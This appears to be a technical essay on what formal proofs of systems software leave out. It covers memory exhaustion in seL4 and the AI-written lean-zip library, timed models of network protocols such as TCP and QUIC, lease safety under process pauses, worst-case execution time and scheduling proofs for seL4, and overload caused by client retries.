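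This makes the equivalent of the extra clause much easier to state, because whether there is enough memory depends only on the caller's region. The kernel checks the size before it changes anything, so a failed request leaves no half-built object behind.

But memory can still run out, so whoever designs the system on top of the kernel has to decide in advance how much each program gets. A program with too small a share will fail even if there is unused memory elsewhere, and seL4's proofs do not show that the shares are sensible.

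### The lean-zip experiment

A recent case involves nearly all of these issues. Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, so a program and the proofs about it can be in the same language. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, describes an experiment by his colleague Kim Morrison. With very little human guidance, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used C compression library, in Lean. The new version, lean-zip, passed the original library's tests. Claude then proved a round-trip theorem: for any data smaller than 1 GB and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original.

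The 1 GB limit came from a requirement in Lean, not from the computer's memory. Lean accepts a function for use in proofs only if it can be shown to finish. A common solution is to give the function a counter, called fuel, that goes down at every step and stops the function at zero. The theorem then needs a condition to ensure that the fuel lasts. Claude chose a limit large enough for the proof to work, and de Moura expected that a human engineer would have avoided it. A June 2026 talk (Lean, 2026) showed a newer version, in which the caller sets a maximum output size and the theorem covers all data up to that size.

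The theorem covers only compressed data that lean-zip itself produced, so it does not apply to damaged or malicious files. It also contains no limit on memory, because a byte array in Lean's logic can have any length.

The blogger kirancodes tested these cases in April 2026, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The experiment used a copy of lean-zip without its theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the testing, also Claude, would not give up early on learning that the code was verified. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, which ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times. Other tools checked for memory errors, such as reads or writes outside a buffer and use of memory after its release, and found none in the application code.

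They did find two faults elsewhere. The first was in the code that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. An archive records the size of each compressed file in it. The code requested that amount of memory without checking whether the archive was actually that large, so a false size could make the program run out of memory and crash. The standard *unzip* program makes this check.

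The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To create a byte array, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own records to the requested size, without checking whether the sum was too large for the machine's integers. If it was, the sum wrapped round to a small number, much as hpke-rs's counter did, and the runtime reserved far too little memory for the request. The function that reads from files would then write past the end of that memory. All versions of Lean 4 up to then had this fault.

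Lean (2026) fixed it in version 4.28.1, released on 14 April. The runtime now checks the arithmetic wherever it allocates memory this way, and a request that is too large produces an out-of-memory error.

The clean result for the application code is impressive, but it is only weak evidence for the value of the round-trip theorem. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, even one with no theorem about what it does, and the testing agent credited Lean's type system and its rules for recursion. The faults also count against de Moura's argument that proving something forces you to state every assumption. This is true of assumptions that the logic can express. Claude had to state the 1 GB limit because the proof would not go through without it, but no one had to state that the allocator works for every size, because Lean's logic has no allocator.

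### When memory runs out after a successful request

Even a model that includes failed memory requests can be wrong about when the failure happens. Linux normally overcommits memory, meaning it lets programs reserve more than the computer has. When a program asks for 1 GB, the kernel usually only records that the program may use those addresses. It finds physical memory for each small section when the program first writes to it. This is efficient because many programs never use all they request. If physical memory runs out, the kernel chooses a process and kills it.

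Suppose that, in the specification, a memory request returns either a usable block or an error, and that a program is proved to handle both. Under Linux, the request can succeed and the failure can come later, when the program writes to that memory. In the model, such a write always succeeds, so the proof does not cover this failure.

The kernel may kill a program for lack of memory even if the program has a proved bound on its own memory use. If a computer has 8 GB and two programs each reserve 6 GB, both requests may succeed. If both programs then use all they reserved, the kernel may kill either of them, including one proved never to need more than 6 GB. An administrator can prevent this by turning overcommitting off, or a program can claim all the physical memory it needs when it starts. Either way, the proof then depends on how the computer is configured. In seL4, the regions that programs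 supply for kernel objects are physical memory from the start, so this particular failure cannot occur there.

A program can also run out of disk space after trying to reserve it. PostgreSQL fills new log files with zeros in advance. On many file systems this reserves the space, so a shortage shows up before there is any real data to write. But some file systems write each new version of a block to a new place instead of overwriting the old one. On these, according to the PostgreSQL wiki, the error is more likely to come when the server writes the actual data.

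One can model a killed process by allowing the program to stop at any instruction. *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System* (Chen, Ziegler and colleagues, 2015) does something close to this for computer crashes. It extends the Hoare triple with a crash condition that describes the states the disk may be in if the machine stops partway through an operation. It also specifies a recovery procedure that runs after the restart. For example, if the machine crashes while FSCQ is renaming a file, then after recovery the rename has happened either completely or not at all.

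FSCQ's crash model assumes that the whole computer stops and restarts. But FSCQ runs as an ordinary process, so Linux could kill it alone when memory is short. All of its lasting data is on disk, so the proof's reasoning about crashes should largely apply to this case too. The files would survive, but they would be unavailable until someone restarted FSCQ, and the proof puts no limit on how often this can happen.

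## How do models of network protocols handle clocks and timeouts?

A client that gets no reply from a file server cannot tell whether Linux has killed the server, the server is slow, or the network has lost the request or the reply. So the client sets a timeout, and if no reply arrives before it expires, the client sends the request again or gives up. Most formal models of protocols include the timeout but leave out its length.

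### Timeouts that may fire at any moment

In the usual untimed model, the network is a collection of messages in transit. It may deliver them in any order, after any delay, and it may lose or duplicate them. A timeout is an action that a program may take at any moment while it waits.

Suppose a client asks a bank's server to add 5 to an account and labels the request with the number 1. When the timeout expires, the client resends the request with the same number. The server remembers which numbers it has handled and ignores repeats. We want to prove that the server never adds the 5 twice. This is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens.

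In the model, the timeout may fire before the first request arrives, while the reply is on its way, or a hundred times in a row. In all these cases, the server adds the 5 at most once. A real client with a one-second timeout can only do things that the model allows, so the proof covers it. The proof still holds if an engineer changes the timeout to ten seconds or if the client's clock runs far too fast.

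The computer scientist Leslie Lamport recommended this approach in a post titled *Re: TLC and RealTime*, arguing that most distributed systems use timeouts only for liveness. He also admitted that he had never had occasion to write a practical real-time specification.

The untimed model cannot express the requirement that a server reply within three seconds. We also cannot prove in it that the client ever gets a reply unless we assume that some messages arrive, because the network may lose all of them. If a protocol's safety depends on timing, an untimed model of it contains runs in which the protocol fails, even if the real system is always fast enough to avoid them.

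### Time as an ordinary variable

One can add time to a model without inventing a new logic. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time*, used a variable called *now*, which holds a real number and never decreases. Ordinary actions take no time, and a separate kind of step moves *now* forward. Timing requirements are then limits on these steps:

- A lower bound prevents an action from happening before *now* reaches a certain value.
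- An upper bound prevents *now* from passing a certain value until the action has happened.

The main example is a queue that receives messages over two wires. One wire holds the message, and the other holds a bit that the sender flips with each new message. The receiver knows that there is a new message when the bit has changed. The receiver sends no acknowledgements, so the sender may send two messages before the receiver looks. The bit has then flipped twice and is back at its old value, so the receiver misses both messages. Without timing, one can prove only that the messages coming out of the queue are some of those that went in, in the same order.

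Suppose the sender waits at least 10 milliseconds between messages and the receiver picks up each message within 8. If a message arrives when *now* is 100, then *now* cannot pass 108 until the receiver has taken it, and the sender cannot send another before 110, so the queue loses no messages. In general, the receiver's maximum delay must be shorter than the sender's minimum gap.

The timed specification is the untimed one with these bounds added. Every run it allows is also a run of the untimed specification, so safety properties proved without time still hold. The bounds also help with liveness, because an action with a deadline must eventually happen if time keeps advancing.

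The model enforces a deadline by stopping time, which may seem absurd. Abadi and Lamport's defense was that a specification describes what is supposed to happen, not how a program achieves it. An upper bound is therefore an assumption about the real system, and the proof gives no evidence that it holds. The method also cannot express probabilistic requirements, such as a limit on the average delay.

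Lamport (2005), in *Real-Time Model Checking is Really Simple*, applied the idea to model checking, in which a program explores all the states a model can reach. Each tick increases *now* by 1, which would create new states endlessly, so the checker treats two states as the same if they differ only in the absolute time.

The test case was a simplified algorithm by Radia Perlman, in which the computers in a network agree on a leader. The leader regularly sends a message, and a computer that does not hear from it for too long times out. Suppose the leader sets its timer to 10 seconds, a timer can fire up to 5 seconds late, and each hop through the network takes up to 3 seconds. A computer two hops away may wait up to 10 + 5 + 2 × 3 = 21 seconds between messages. If it timed out after 18 seconds, it could do so while the leader was still working. The 5-second allowance covers both slow reactions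 and timers that run at slightly the wrong speed.

Lamport compared an ordinary model checker, TLC, with Uppaal, which was designed for real-time systems. With the timings above and three computers, TLC took 255 seconds and Uppaal took 9.4 seconds. But when messages could take twice as long to arrive as the interval between them, Uppaal ran out of memory, even on a network of 30 machines, while TLC finished in 270 seconds. Up to 12 messages were then in transit at once, each with its own timer, which probably explains the difference. In a note on the accompanying report, *Real Time is Really Simple* (2005), Lamport complained that researchers had written hundreds of papers and theses about special real-time logics when a variable would usually be enough.

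### Specifications in which time gets stuck

Upper and lower bounds can contradict each other. Suppose the queue must send each message within 3 seconds of its reaching the front, but must also wait at least 5 seconds before sending it. If a message reaches the front at time 100, *now* cannot pass 103 until the queue has sent it, and the queue cannot send it before 105. Time can still advance in ever smaller steps, to 102, 102.5, 102.75 and so on, but it never passes 103. Abadi and Lamport call such a specification Zeno, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve endless series of such steps.

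A Zeno specification can make useless theorems true. In the example, one can prove that no message spends more than 3 seconds at the front of the queue. The queue never sends anything, and the proof is valid only because time stops before the 3 seconds are over.

Requiring *now* to grow without limit does not help, because the only runs left are those in which no message ever arrives. The specification then restricts the sender, although it was meant to restrict only the queue. Abadi and Lamport instead require that any finite run the specification allows can be extended to one in which time grows without limit. They proved that simple conditions guarantee this. For the queue, the minimum delay before sending must not exceed the maximum. Lamport later showed how to test for the problem with a model checker. In the three-computer network, this test took about twice as long as checking correctness.

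### A model of TCP with timers

The largest test of these ideas on real protocols concerned TCP, which most internet traffic long relied on for reliable delivery. *Engineering with Logic* (Bishop, Fairbairn and colleagues, 2018) specifies TCP, UDP and the sockets interface, the system calls through which programs use both protocols. The project took about 11 person-years, and the specification of a single endpoint fills 386 pages.

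The TCP model has to include time, because timers drive much of what TCP does, such as resending data when no acknowledgement arrives in time. In the model, time passes in steps of any length, but no step may skip a deadline. A call that waits for 30 seconds returns after at least 30 seconds and at most 30 seconds plus a maximum scheduling delay. Each computer's clock may run slightly fast or slow, within fixed limits. Many timed models require an action to happen as soon as it becomes possible. The modellers rejected this rule as too inflexible, because an operating system can delay almost anything. They did not need to exclude Zeno behaviour (infinitely many steps in a finite time) in general, since they reasoned only about finite recordings, but they did design the model so that time would not get stuck.

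The published standards for TCP are in English and leave many details open, so the team treated the behaviour of existing systems as the real standard. They ran several thousand tests on FreeBSD, Linux and Windows XP and recorded the system calls and network messages, with the time of each. A checker then tried to find a run of the model that matched each recording. This is difficult because many of TCP's choices, such as the starting number for its messages, are hidden at first, and others may affect the recording only many steps later. The checker kept a list of constraints on each unknown value and backtracked when they contradicted each other. Since it worked inside the proof assistant HOL4, each success was a machine-checked proof that the model allowed the recording.

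The checker accepted 2,526 of 2,603 UDP recordings (97%) and 1,004 of 1,095 TCP recordings (92%). The TCP figure is for FreeBSD only. Of the 91 TCP failures, 48 came from the checker or the tests, mostly because the checker ran out of memory. The other 43 came from about 20 errors in the specification, which the team did not have the staff to fix. The team also noted around 30 oddities in the real systems. For example, FreeBSD wrongly updated its estimate of the network's round-trip time after repeated timeouts.

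These percentages show that the model is rarely too strict, but it could still be too loose. Bishop and colleagues acknowledged this and said their model would need further constraints before it described a working implementation. For instance, it does not require TCP to pace its sending by the acknowledgements it receives. Most of the TCP tests were also short, so they did not fully explore how TCP behaves on a congested network.

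The team also wrote a simpler specification of what the two ends of a connection achieve together, and it shows how easy it is to get timing wrong. In the detailed model, sending a TCP message restarts a timer that also governs other messages waiting to be sent. The simpler specification omitted this at first, so it required those other messages to be sent too early. The team found the mistake with only 30 tests, none of which involved lost messages or severe delays.

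### Testing QUIC with and without a clock

QUIC is a newer protocol that combines reliable delivery with encryption, and HTTP/3, the current version of the web's main protocol, is based on it. *Formal specification and testing of QUIC* (McMillan and Zuck, 2019) specifies QUIC's messages in the language of Ivy, a verification tool. One rule is that a sender never uses the same packet number twice. Ivy uses such rules to generate a test program that acts as the client or the server, sends random but legal messages and checks every answer. The tests exposed crashes, violations of the draft standard and a leak of memory contents similar to the Heartbleed bug.

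In *Verifying QUIC implementations using Ivy*, first presented in 2021, Crochet, Rousseaux and colleagues (2025) updated the specification to a later draft and tested seven servers and seven clients. They found wrong or missing error codes and problems when a client moved to a new network address. They also found that one passage in the draft could reasonably be read in two ways, and picoquic, one of the tested programs, passed under only one of them.

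None of these tests could check a deadline. Rousseaux, Crochet and colleagues (2025), in *Network Simulator-centric Compositional Testing*, explain that the specification could not express one and that the test program itself disturbed the timing. Ivy solves a set of constraints to produce each message, which can take longer than the protocol's timeouts, so the program under test may resend a message only because the tester is slow. Delays also vary from run to run, so a fault that appears once may not appear again.

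One solution is to give Ivy access to a clock and run everything inside Shadow, a network simulator that executes real programs but intercepts their system calls, including those that read the time. The simulated clock jumps from one event to the next. If a message takes 20 milliseconds each way, the program under test gets its answer after 40 simulated milliseconds, even if Ivy spent five real seconds computing it. Running a test again with the same random seed gives the same result.

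With this set-up, they tested how picoquic handles idle connections. Under the QUIC standard, a connection closes silently after it has been idle for an agreed time. The tester stopped sending at a random point and waited. Picoquic closed the connection too early because it gave up after a certain number of resent messages. The standard allows a program to end a connection early but requires it to tell the other side. The developers accepted a correction. An untimed specification could not have caught this fault, because it allows the idle timeout to fire at any moment.

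Rousseaux and colleagues also specified QUIC's rules for detecting lost messages and limiting congestion, and found no violations in picoquic, the only implementation they tested. In *PANTHER*, Crochet, Aoga and Legay (2025) have since packaged Ivy and Shadow into a general tool for testing protocols, but they report no new faults. The simulated clock moves only from event to event, so a server that needs four seconds to compute each reply may appear to answer at once.

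### A lease, two clocks and a pause

Leases are a common example of safety that depends on time. Suppose a lock server gives program A the exclusive right to write to a file for 10 seconds. After that, the server may give the right to program B, even if it has received no message from A, which may have crashed. A and B must never write during the same period, because one could overwrite the other's changes.

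The obvious worry is that the clocks run at different rates. Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) gives a bound on how far apart synchronised clocks can drift. This example assumes that each clock runs fast or slow by at most 200 parts per million, which is 2 milliseconds in 10 seconds. In the worst case, the server's clock is fast and counts 10 seconds in 9.998 seconds of real time. To be safe, A stops writing when its own clock shows 9.99 seconds since it requested the lease. If A's clock is slow, this happens after 9.992 seconds of real time, so A stops at least 6 milliseconds before B can start.

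A proof of this design needs one more assumption, which is that a write reaches the disk less than 6 milliseconds after A has checked its clock. Now suppose that the operating system pauses A for 12 seconds at the worst moment:

| Seconds since the lease began | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A checks its clock, sees that almost 9 seconds remain, and is paused before it can write |
| 10 | The lease expires and the server gives a new one to B |
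| 11 | B writes to the file |
| 13 | A resumes with its next instruction, the write, and overwrites B's data |

The assumed upper bound on the time between the check and the write failed, although the clocks were never wrong by more than 3 milliseconds. In a model like Abadi and Lamport's, this bound would stop *now* from advancing until A had written, so the model would contain no run with a 12-second pause. A model that treated the check and the write as a single step would also leave out this failure.

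Checking the clock again just before writing does not help, because the pause can come after the second check, or the network can delay the write. A larger safety margin helps only if one knows how long a pause can last. Ordinary operating systems do not guarantee a limit on pauses, which is one reason to want proved bounds on execution time and scheduling.

Alternatively, the disk server can do the checking. The lock server gives each lease a number, called a token, that is higher than the last one. Say A gets 7 and B gets 8. Each write carries its lease's token, and the disk server remembers the highest token it has seen and rejects anything lower. B's write at 11 seconds raises the stored number to 8, so the disk server rejects A's write at 13 seconds. This works however long a pause lasts and however wrong the clocks are. The rule that accepted tokens never go down does not involve time,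 so one can prove it in an untimed model.

If A's late write arrives before the disk server has seen token 8, the server accepts it, even though B already has the lease. This does no harm as long as B presents its token before it first reads the file, because B then sees A's change. For the method to work, the lock server must also never issue the same number twice, the disk server must remember the highest number it has seen when it restarts, and the protected resource must be able to compare numbers, which a simple device may be unable to do.

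The lease still needs a time limit so that B can take over if A crashes, but the timeout can now safely fire at any moment. If it fires too early, A loses the lease and has to ask for a new one, and if it fires late, B waits longer.

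## Can a kernel's execution time and scheduling be proved?

Without tokens, a lease is safe only if the operating system never pauses a program for longer than the safety margin. Proving this requires an upper bound on how long each piece of code can take, called its worst-case execution time (WCET), and a proof about which programs the scheduler runs first. Researchers have produced both for small kernels, but a WCET bound requires detailed knowledge of the processor, and seL4 currently has no valid bound.

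### How to compute a WCET bound

Tests show only how long particular runs took, and the slowest possible run may not be among them. A worst-case execution time (WCET) tool therefore analyses the program without running it. It works on the binary because the compiler rearranges the source code.

The tool splits the binary into basic blocks, which are sequences of instructions that always run from start to finish. It builds a control-flow graph showing which block can follow which. Each loop needs a limit on how many times it can repeat, and a model of the processor supplies a maximum time for each block. The tool then solves an optimisation problem to find the slowest path through the graph.

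Suppose a kernel routine handles requests of up to eight words:

| Block | Longest time | How often it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Check the request | 10 cycles | once |
| Copy one word | 20 cycles | up to 8 times |
| Delete an object | 50 cycles | once, for a delete request |
| Report a status | 5 cycles | once, for a status request |
| Return | 10 cycles | once |

Let w be the number of words, and let d be 1 for a delete request and 0 for a status request. The total is 20 + 20w + 50d + 5(1 − d) cycles. Since w is at most 8, the maximum is 230, for a delete request of eight words.

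Now suppose that delete requests never have more than two words. The 230-cycle path is then infeasible (no real run can follow it), and we can exclude it by adding the condition w ≤ 8 − 6d. A delete request now takes at most 110 cycles and a status request at most 185, so the bound drops to 185. Overlooking the infeasible path would have left the bound too high but still safe. A loop limit that is too low is much worse, because the code could then take longer than the bound.

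A block's execution time also depends on what is in the cache. Chronos, the tool first used for seL4, sorts memory accesses into hits, misses and unclear cases. If a hit takes 1 cycle and a miss takes 100, an unclear access may take anything from 1 to 100. Computed bounds are therefore often several times higher than measured times.

### The 2011 analysis of seL4

In *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel*, Blackham, Shi and colleagues (2011) computed the first such bounds for a kernel that protects programs' memory from each other. They bounded how long an interrupt can wait before the program that handles it starts. The kernel, seL4, runs with interrupts switched off, which makes it much easier to verify because nothing can interrupt its work. During long operations, it checks for waiting interrupts at chosen places, called preemption points. The longest delay is therefore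 the longest time the kernel can run without reaching a preemption point, plus the time to deliver the interrupt.

The team used an Arm Cortex-A8 processor at 800 MHz. They switched off the second-level cache because their tools could not yet model it. They also switched off branch prediction and speculative prefetching to make the measurements more predictable. The remaining caches replace data at random, so the analysis could rely on only 8 of the 32 kB in each. The team entered limits for all 56 loops by hand. The optimisation had 2.3 million variables and took about four hours.

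The first result was over 20 milliseconds, but for an infeasible path. The team excluded such paths by hand until the slowest remaining one was feasible, then built tests to follow the slowest paths on real hardware:

| Kernel entry | Computed bound | Longest time measured |
|---|---|---|
| System call, all calls allowed | 1,634.8 µs | 305.2 µs |
| System call, only messages and yielding allowed | 387.4 µs | 46.4 µs |
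| Page fault | 175.5 µs | 18.9 µs |
| Interrupt | 104.7 µs | 13.1 µs |

An interrupt therefore reaches its handler within 1.74 milliseconds if programs are allowed to make any system call, and within 0.49 milliseconds if they are only allowed to exchange messages and yield the processor.

The bounds are 5 to 10 times the measured times. Most of this gap probably comes from the hardware rather than from infeasible paths. In separate tests where the analysis and the processor followed the same path, the computed times were still about six times the measured ones on average. The measurements may also be too low, because nobody can force a cache with random replacement into its worst state.

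The analysis also found a problem in the scheduler. When a thread stopped to wait for a message, the scheduler left it in the list of ready threads, because it would often be ready again before the scheduler next checked the list. This usually saved time, but if thousands of threads were waiting, the scheduler had to remove them all before it found one to run. The team changed the scheduler to keep waiting threads off the list. A functional proof could not have found this problem, because the old scheduler did eventually pick a suitable thread.

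Blackham and colleagues also added preemption points to the operations that create and delete objects. They had not finished verifying these changes, so their execution-time bounds applied to a slightly different kernel from the one with the functional proof.

### Loop limits from the functional proof

seL4's functional proof had already helped with timing analysis in 2011. For example, the kernel's code contains infinite loops that run only if an internal check fails. The proof shows that these checks never fail, so the analysis could ignore the loops. But people still had to enter the limits for the other loops by hand, and a mistake could have made the timing bounds too low.

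Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* describes a later analysis, published in 2017, that took this information from the proofs instead. The group extended its C-to-binary proof tools to carry facts about the C code over to the binary as well. For instance, when a program refers to a kernel object, the kernel looks up a 32-bit address in a series of tables. The functional proof shows that each table uses up at least one bit of the address, so the lookup loop runs at most 32 times. An analysis of the binary alone could not establish this limit, because it depends on how the kernel sets up the tables.

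The team added 23 such facts to the C code and proved them. The tools then found limits for all 69 loops that needed one, compared with 48 when they used only the binary. They also automatically excluded infeasible paths, including one from 2011 in which replying to a message seemed to trigger the slow deletion of a large object. The kernel can delete only a one-time permission to reply at that point, which takes little time.

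On an older Arm processor at 532 MHz, excluding infeasible paths reduced the execution-time bound for a system with few permitted calls from 1.19 million cycles to 532,000, or about 1 millisecond. With all calls allowed and objects of up to 64 kB, the bound was still 6.3 million cycles, mainly because of one loop. This figure assumed preemption points in three slow operations that did not have them yet.

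The group did verify one new preemption point, in the code that creates objects. The change added only 62 lines of C and removed 56, but it took an experienced engineer nine weeks and required about 20,000 lines of changes to the proofs. Programs could then create objects of any size without raising the 1-millisecond bound.

The loop limits had proofs, but the processor's timing model rested on documentation and measurements, so these bounds were still not theorems in the same sense as functional correctness.

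### Processors without published timings

Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, call the original analysis "completely meaningless" for today's kernel and acknowledge that seL4 has lost any hard real-time guarantees (that it always meets its deadlines). The kernel has changed a lot, and nobody maintains Chronos any more. Many newer processors are also harder to analyse because they execute instructions out of order, starting later instructions while an earlier one waits for data. An instruction's timing then depends on many others around it. On some of these processors, a cache hit can even make a sequence of instructions slower than a miss would, so assuming a miss each time is not always safe. Arm stopped publishing instruction timings when it introduced out-of-order processors, even for its simpler processors, although it later resumed for those.

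Sillitoe and colleagues are rebuilding the analysis for 64-bit RISC-V processors, some of which have openly published designs. They adapted another tool, Heptane, which can now process the whole kernel in about three hours. The main developer, a recent graduate new to WCET analysis, worked on the adaptation for five to six months.

But the analysis still uses placeholder numbers. For example, it assumes that every loop runs ten times. The resulting figure of 21 million cycles is not an upper bound, because some kernel loops can run far more than ten times. Some have no fixed limit, because they go through queues whose length depends on the system's configuration. Their bounds will have to depend on the configuration too, or the kernel will need more preemption points.

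The team examines the design of CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor, to find real instruction timings. They first simulate each of its execution units with random inputs and record the longest time. If a division never takes more than 34 cycles in these tests, for example, a model checker then tries to prove that no input takes longer. If it finds one that does, the engineers either raise the limit or correct their assumptions about which inputs can occur. They expect to finish in the first quarter of 2027. The work also matters for secrecy, because one defence against timing leaks pads each switch between security domains to its worst-case execution time.

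### Processor time as a controlled resource

Even on a fast kernel, strict priorities let the highest-priority thread occupy the processor indefinitely. *Scheduling-Context Capabilities* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an autonomous aircraft whose flight control runs ten times a second and has 2 milliseconds to finish each time. The network driver needs a higher priority because it has to react faster, even though a lost packet does little harm and a missed flight-control deadline could be disastrous. If the driver gets stuck in a loop, flight control never runs.

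Lyons and colleagues therefore added scheduling contexts to seL4. A scheduling context has a budget and a period, and a thread can run only while it has a scheduling context with budget left. With a budget of 2 milliseconds and a period of 10 milliseconds, the driver gets at most 20% of the processor, even if it is stuck. A program needs explicit authority to use a scheduling context, just as it does to use memory.

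The budget is a maximum, and the thread may get less. The designer may assign budgets that total more than the whole processor, which is often sensible because worst-case times can be far longer than typical ones. But if three threads each have a budget of 50% and the two with the highest priority use all of theirs, the third gets nothing. Someone still has to show that the important threads get enough time before their deadlines.

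Scheduling contexts are part of the kernel's MCS (mixed-criticality systems) variant. According to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, Proofcraft has proved the functional correctness of this variant on RISC-V. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) lists the corresponding proof for 64-bit Arm as ongoing and says that this work on MCS uncovered several of the issues fixed in the release. These proofs cover how the kernel handles budgets, but not how long that takes.

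### Response-time analysis

Suppose several tasks share one processor, each repeats at regular intervals, and a task with a higher priority always interrupts one with a lower priority. A task's response time R is the longest it can take from becoming ready to finishing. Response-time analysis finds it with this equation:

R = C + sum of ceil(R/Tj) × Cj

C is the task's own WCET. The sum covers all tasks with a higher priority, where Cj is the WCET of task j and Tj is its period. "Ceil" rounds up to a whole number, so ceil(R/Tj) is the number of times task j can start within R. Because R is on both sides, one starts with R = C and recalculates until R stops changing.

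Suppose a task has C = 4 milliseconds and one higher-priority task needs 2 milliseconds in every 5. In 4 milliseconds, the higher-priority task can start once, so R becomes 4 + 2 = 6. In 6 milliseconds it can start twice, so R becomes 4 + 2 × 2 = 8. In 8 milliseconds it can still start only twice, so the final value of R is 8 milliseconds.

If the higher-priority task needs 3 milliseconds instead of 2, R goes from 4 to 7 and then to 10, where it stays. If it needs 4, R is 20. A small error in one task's WCET can therefore greatly change another task's response time.

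Now suppose the lower-priority task is due to start every 10 milliseconds and must finish before its next start. It meets this deadline in the first two cases, even though the two tasks together need 100% of the processor in the second (3/5 + 4/10). Lyons and colleagues mention a simpler test, which guarantees that all tasks meet their deadlines if they need less than about 69% of the processor in total and those with shorter periods have higher priority. Response-time analysis is more precise because it uses the tasks' actual periods.

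A proved WCET for the kernel also gives a bound on how long a task that becomes ready may have to wait for a kernel operation already in progress. If that wait is at most 1 millisecond, we add 1 to C, and R rises from 8 to 9. If the kernel uses a scheduling context to limit the higher-priority thread to 2 milliseconds in any 5, the bound of 8 holds even if that thread is faulty and never stops by itself.

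The equation also assumes that tasks do not pause partway through. Suppose the higher-priority task becomes ready at time 0, waits 3 milliseconds for a device, and then runs from 3 to 5. It becomes ready again at 5 and runs immediately until 7. If the lower-priority task becomes ready at 3, it has to wait until 7. It then runs until 10, is interrupted, and finishes at 13. That is 10 milliseconds after it became ready, but the equation gives 8. *CertiCAN*, a paper on checking such analyses by machine, mentions a recent series of errors in published analyses of tasks that pause, as well as a flaw in the original response-time analysis for CAN, a network common in cars.

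### Machine-checked scheduling

Prosa is a library of machine-checked proofs about response-time analysis. Since October 2025 it has also covered "non-ideal" processors, which do not always give a task their full capacity. A Python library that implements Prosa's verified analyses followed in January 2026.

A proof about an equation does not show that a real scheduler behaves as the equation assumes. *RefinedProsa* (Bedarkar, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2025) therefore connects Prosa to RefinedC, a tool for verifying C programs. Earlier proofs about the timing of C schedulers covered only schedulers that divide time into regular ticks. RefinedProsa is for interrupt-free schedulers, which are common in very small devices. Bedarkar and colleagues applied it to Rössl, a simple scheduler that lets each task finish before starting another.

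Letting each task finish before another starts changes the response times. In the example above, the 4-millisecond task might start just before the 2-millisecond task becomes ready. The 2-millisecond task then waits almost 4 milliseconds and finishes after almost 6, when its next run is already due, so it misses its deadline despite having the higher priority.

Yale University's CertiKOS team added a real-time scheduler to a single-processor version of its verified kernel and proved, down to the assembly code, that the time slots each component gets do not depend on what the others do, a property called temporal isolation. The proof assumes that components cannot affect each other's speed through shared hardware. If one component pushes another's data out of the cache, the second still gets its full time slot but may get less done in it.

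These proofs all take each task's worst-case execution time (WCET) as given, so a wrong WCET can invalidate the deadline guarantee even if the scheduler is correct.

### Calls that wait for another program

Response-time analysis is hardest to apply to programs that wait for each other, and programs on seL4 do this constantly. Even the functional proofs for these programs are incomplete. *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues, 2024) reports automatic proofs about a small library for building systems on seL4. The proof of the library's main loop assumes Hoare triples for the kernel's system calls, but Sison pointed out in July 2026 that nobody has proved these triples.

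When program A calls *seL4_Recv* to receive a signal that program B has already sent with *seL4_Signal*, the call returns immediately. Even for this simple case, Sison's team needed new lemmas. The existing ones were mostly too general, and the proof also has to show that the kernel changes nothing else that matters to A, such as which memory A can write to.

If there is no signal yet, A has to wait while the kernel handles unrelated system calls and interrupts. Sison's approach is to find a condition that holds for as long as A is waiting, and then to prove three things:

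- A's call makes the condition true.
- No unrelated system call or interrupt makes it false.
- When B sends the signal while the condition holds, A's call returns with the right result.

The second step could reveal an error in the kernel. Sison argues that if an unrelated call could make the condition false in a properly built Microkit system, the kernel itself would be incorrect.

Earlier projects avoided this difficulty. The verified core of Verve, another operating system, offered only functions that never wait. The CertiKOS project verified a call that waits for input or output, but not one that waits for another program.

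Even a finished proof of this kind would apply only to calls that return. If B never sends the signal, the triple for *seL4_Recv* is still true, just as the triple for Hoare's division program is true when y is 0, and it is also true if the signal comes an hour late. Proving a deadline for A would require B's response time, the response times of any programs B waits for, and the WCET of every kernel operation along the way. Trustworthy Systems plans a framework for proving deadlines of critical programs on seL4, but the framework first needs correct instruction timings and loop limits.

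## Why can a system that meets its specification still fail under load?

Response-time analysis gives an upper limit on the response time of a task on one processor. A large online service usually has a looser target, such as replying to 99% of requests within 100 milliseconds. A liveness property such as "every request eventually gets a reply" does not guarantee this, because a service that takes an hour to answer each request still satisfies it.

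A target for 99% of requests is also harder to prove than a deadline for all of them. Abadi and Lamport's variable for time can express a deadline but not a probability. If the network may lose messages, a model like theirs includes runs in which it loses the first thousand requests, and none of them gets a reply in time. A claim about 99% of requests therefore needs probabilities for delays and losses, along with figures for how many requests arrive and how many the servers can handle.

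In *Formal Methods Only Solve Half My Problems* (2022), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), argued that safety and liveness are only a small part of what designers need to know. Brooker values formal methods for finding faults that lose or corrupt data, but they do not predict a service's latency, cost, hardware needs or behaviour under overload. Engineers estimate these with prototypes, equations and simulations. Prototypes take too long to build while a team is still comparing designs, equations become difficult for complex systems, and simulation results are sensitive to modelling assumptions. Brooker wanted one tool that could check a design's correctness and predict its performance from real-world data. Overload has caused enough serious outages to justify his complaint.

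### Overload that outlasts its cause

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second, in order of arrival, and its clients send 900. If a client gets no reply within one second, it sends the request again, up to three times. Each attempt requires the same amount of work from the server.

Now demand rises to 2,000 requests a second. After half a second, 500 requests are waiting, which is half a second's work. If the surge ends there, no request has timed out, and the queue empties within five seconds.

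If the surge lasts two seconds, 2,000 requests are waiting, and a new one waits two seconds. Clients start to time out and retry, which makes the queue longer. Once the wait exceeds four seconds, every client makes all four attempts and gives up before a reply arrives. Demand is back at 900 requests a second, but these now produce 3,600 attempts, and the server runs at full speed producing replies that arrive too late to be useful.

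No safety property has failed. The server can still ignore repeats correctly, and it eventually answers every message in its queue.

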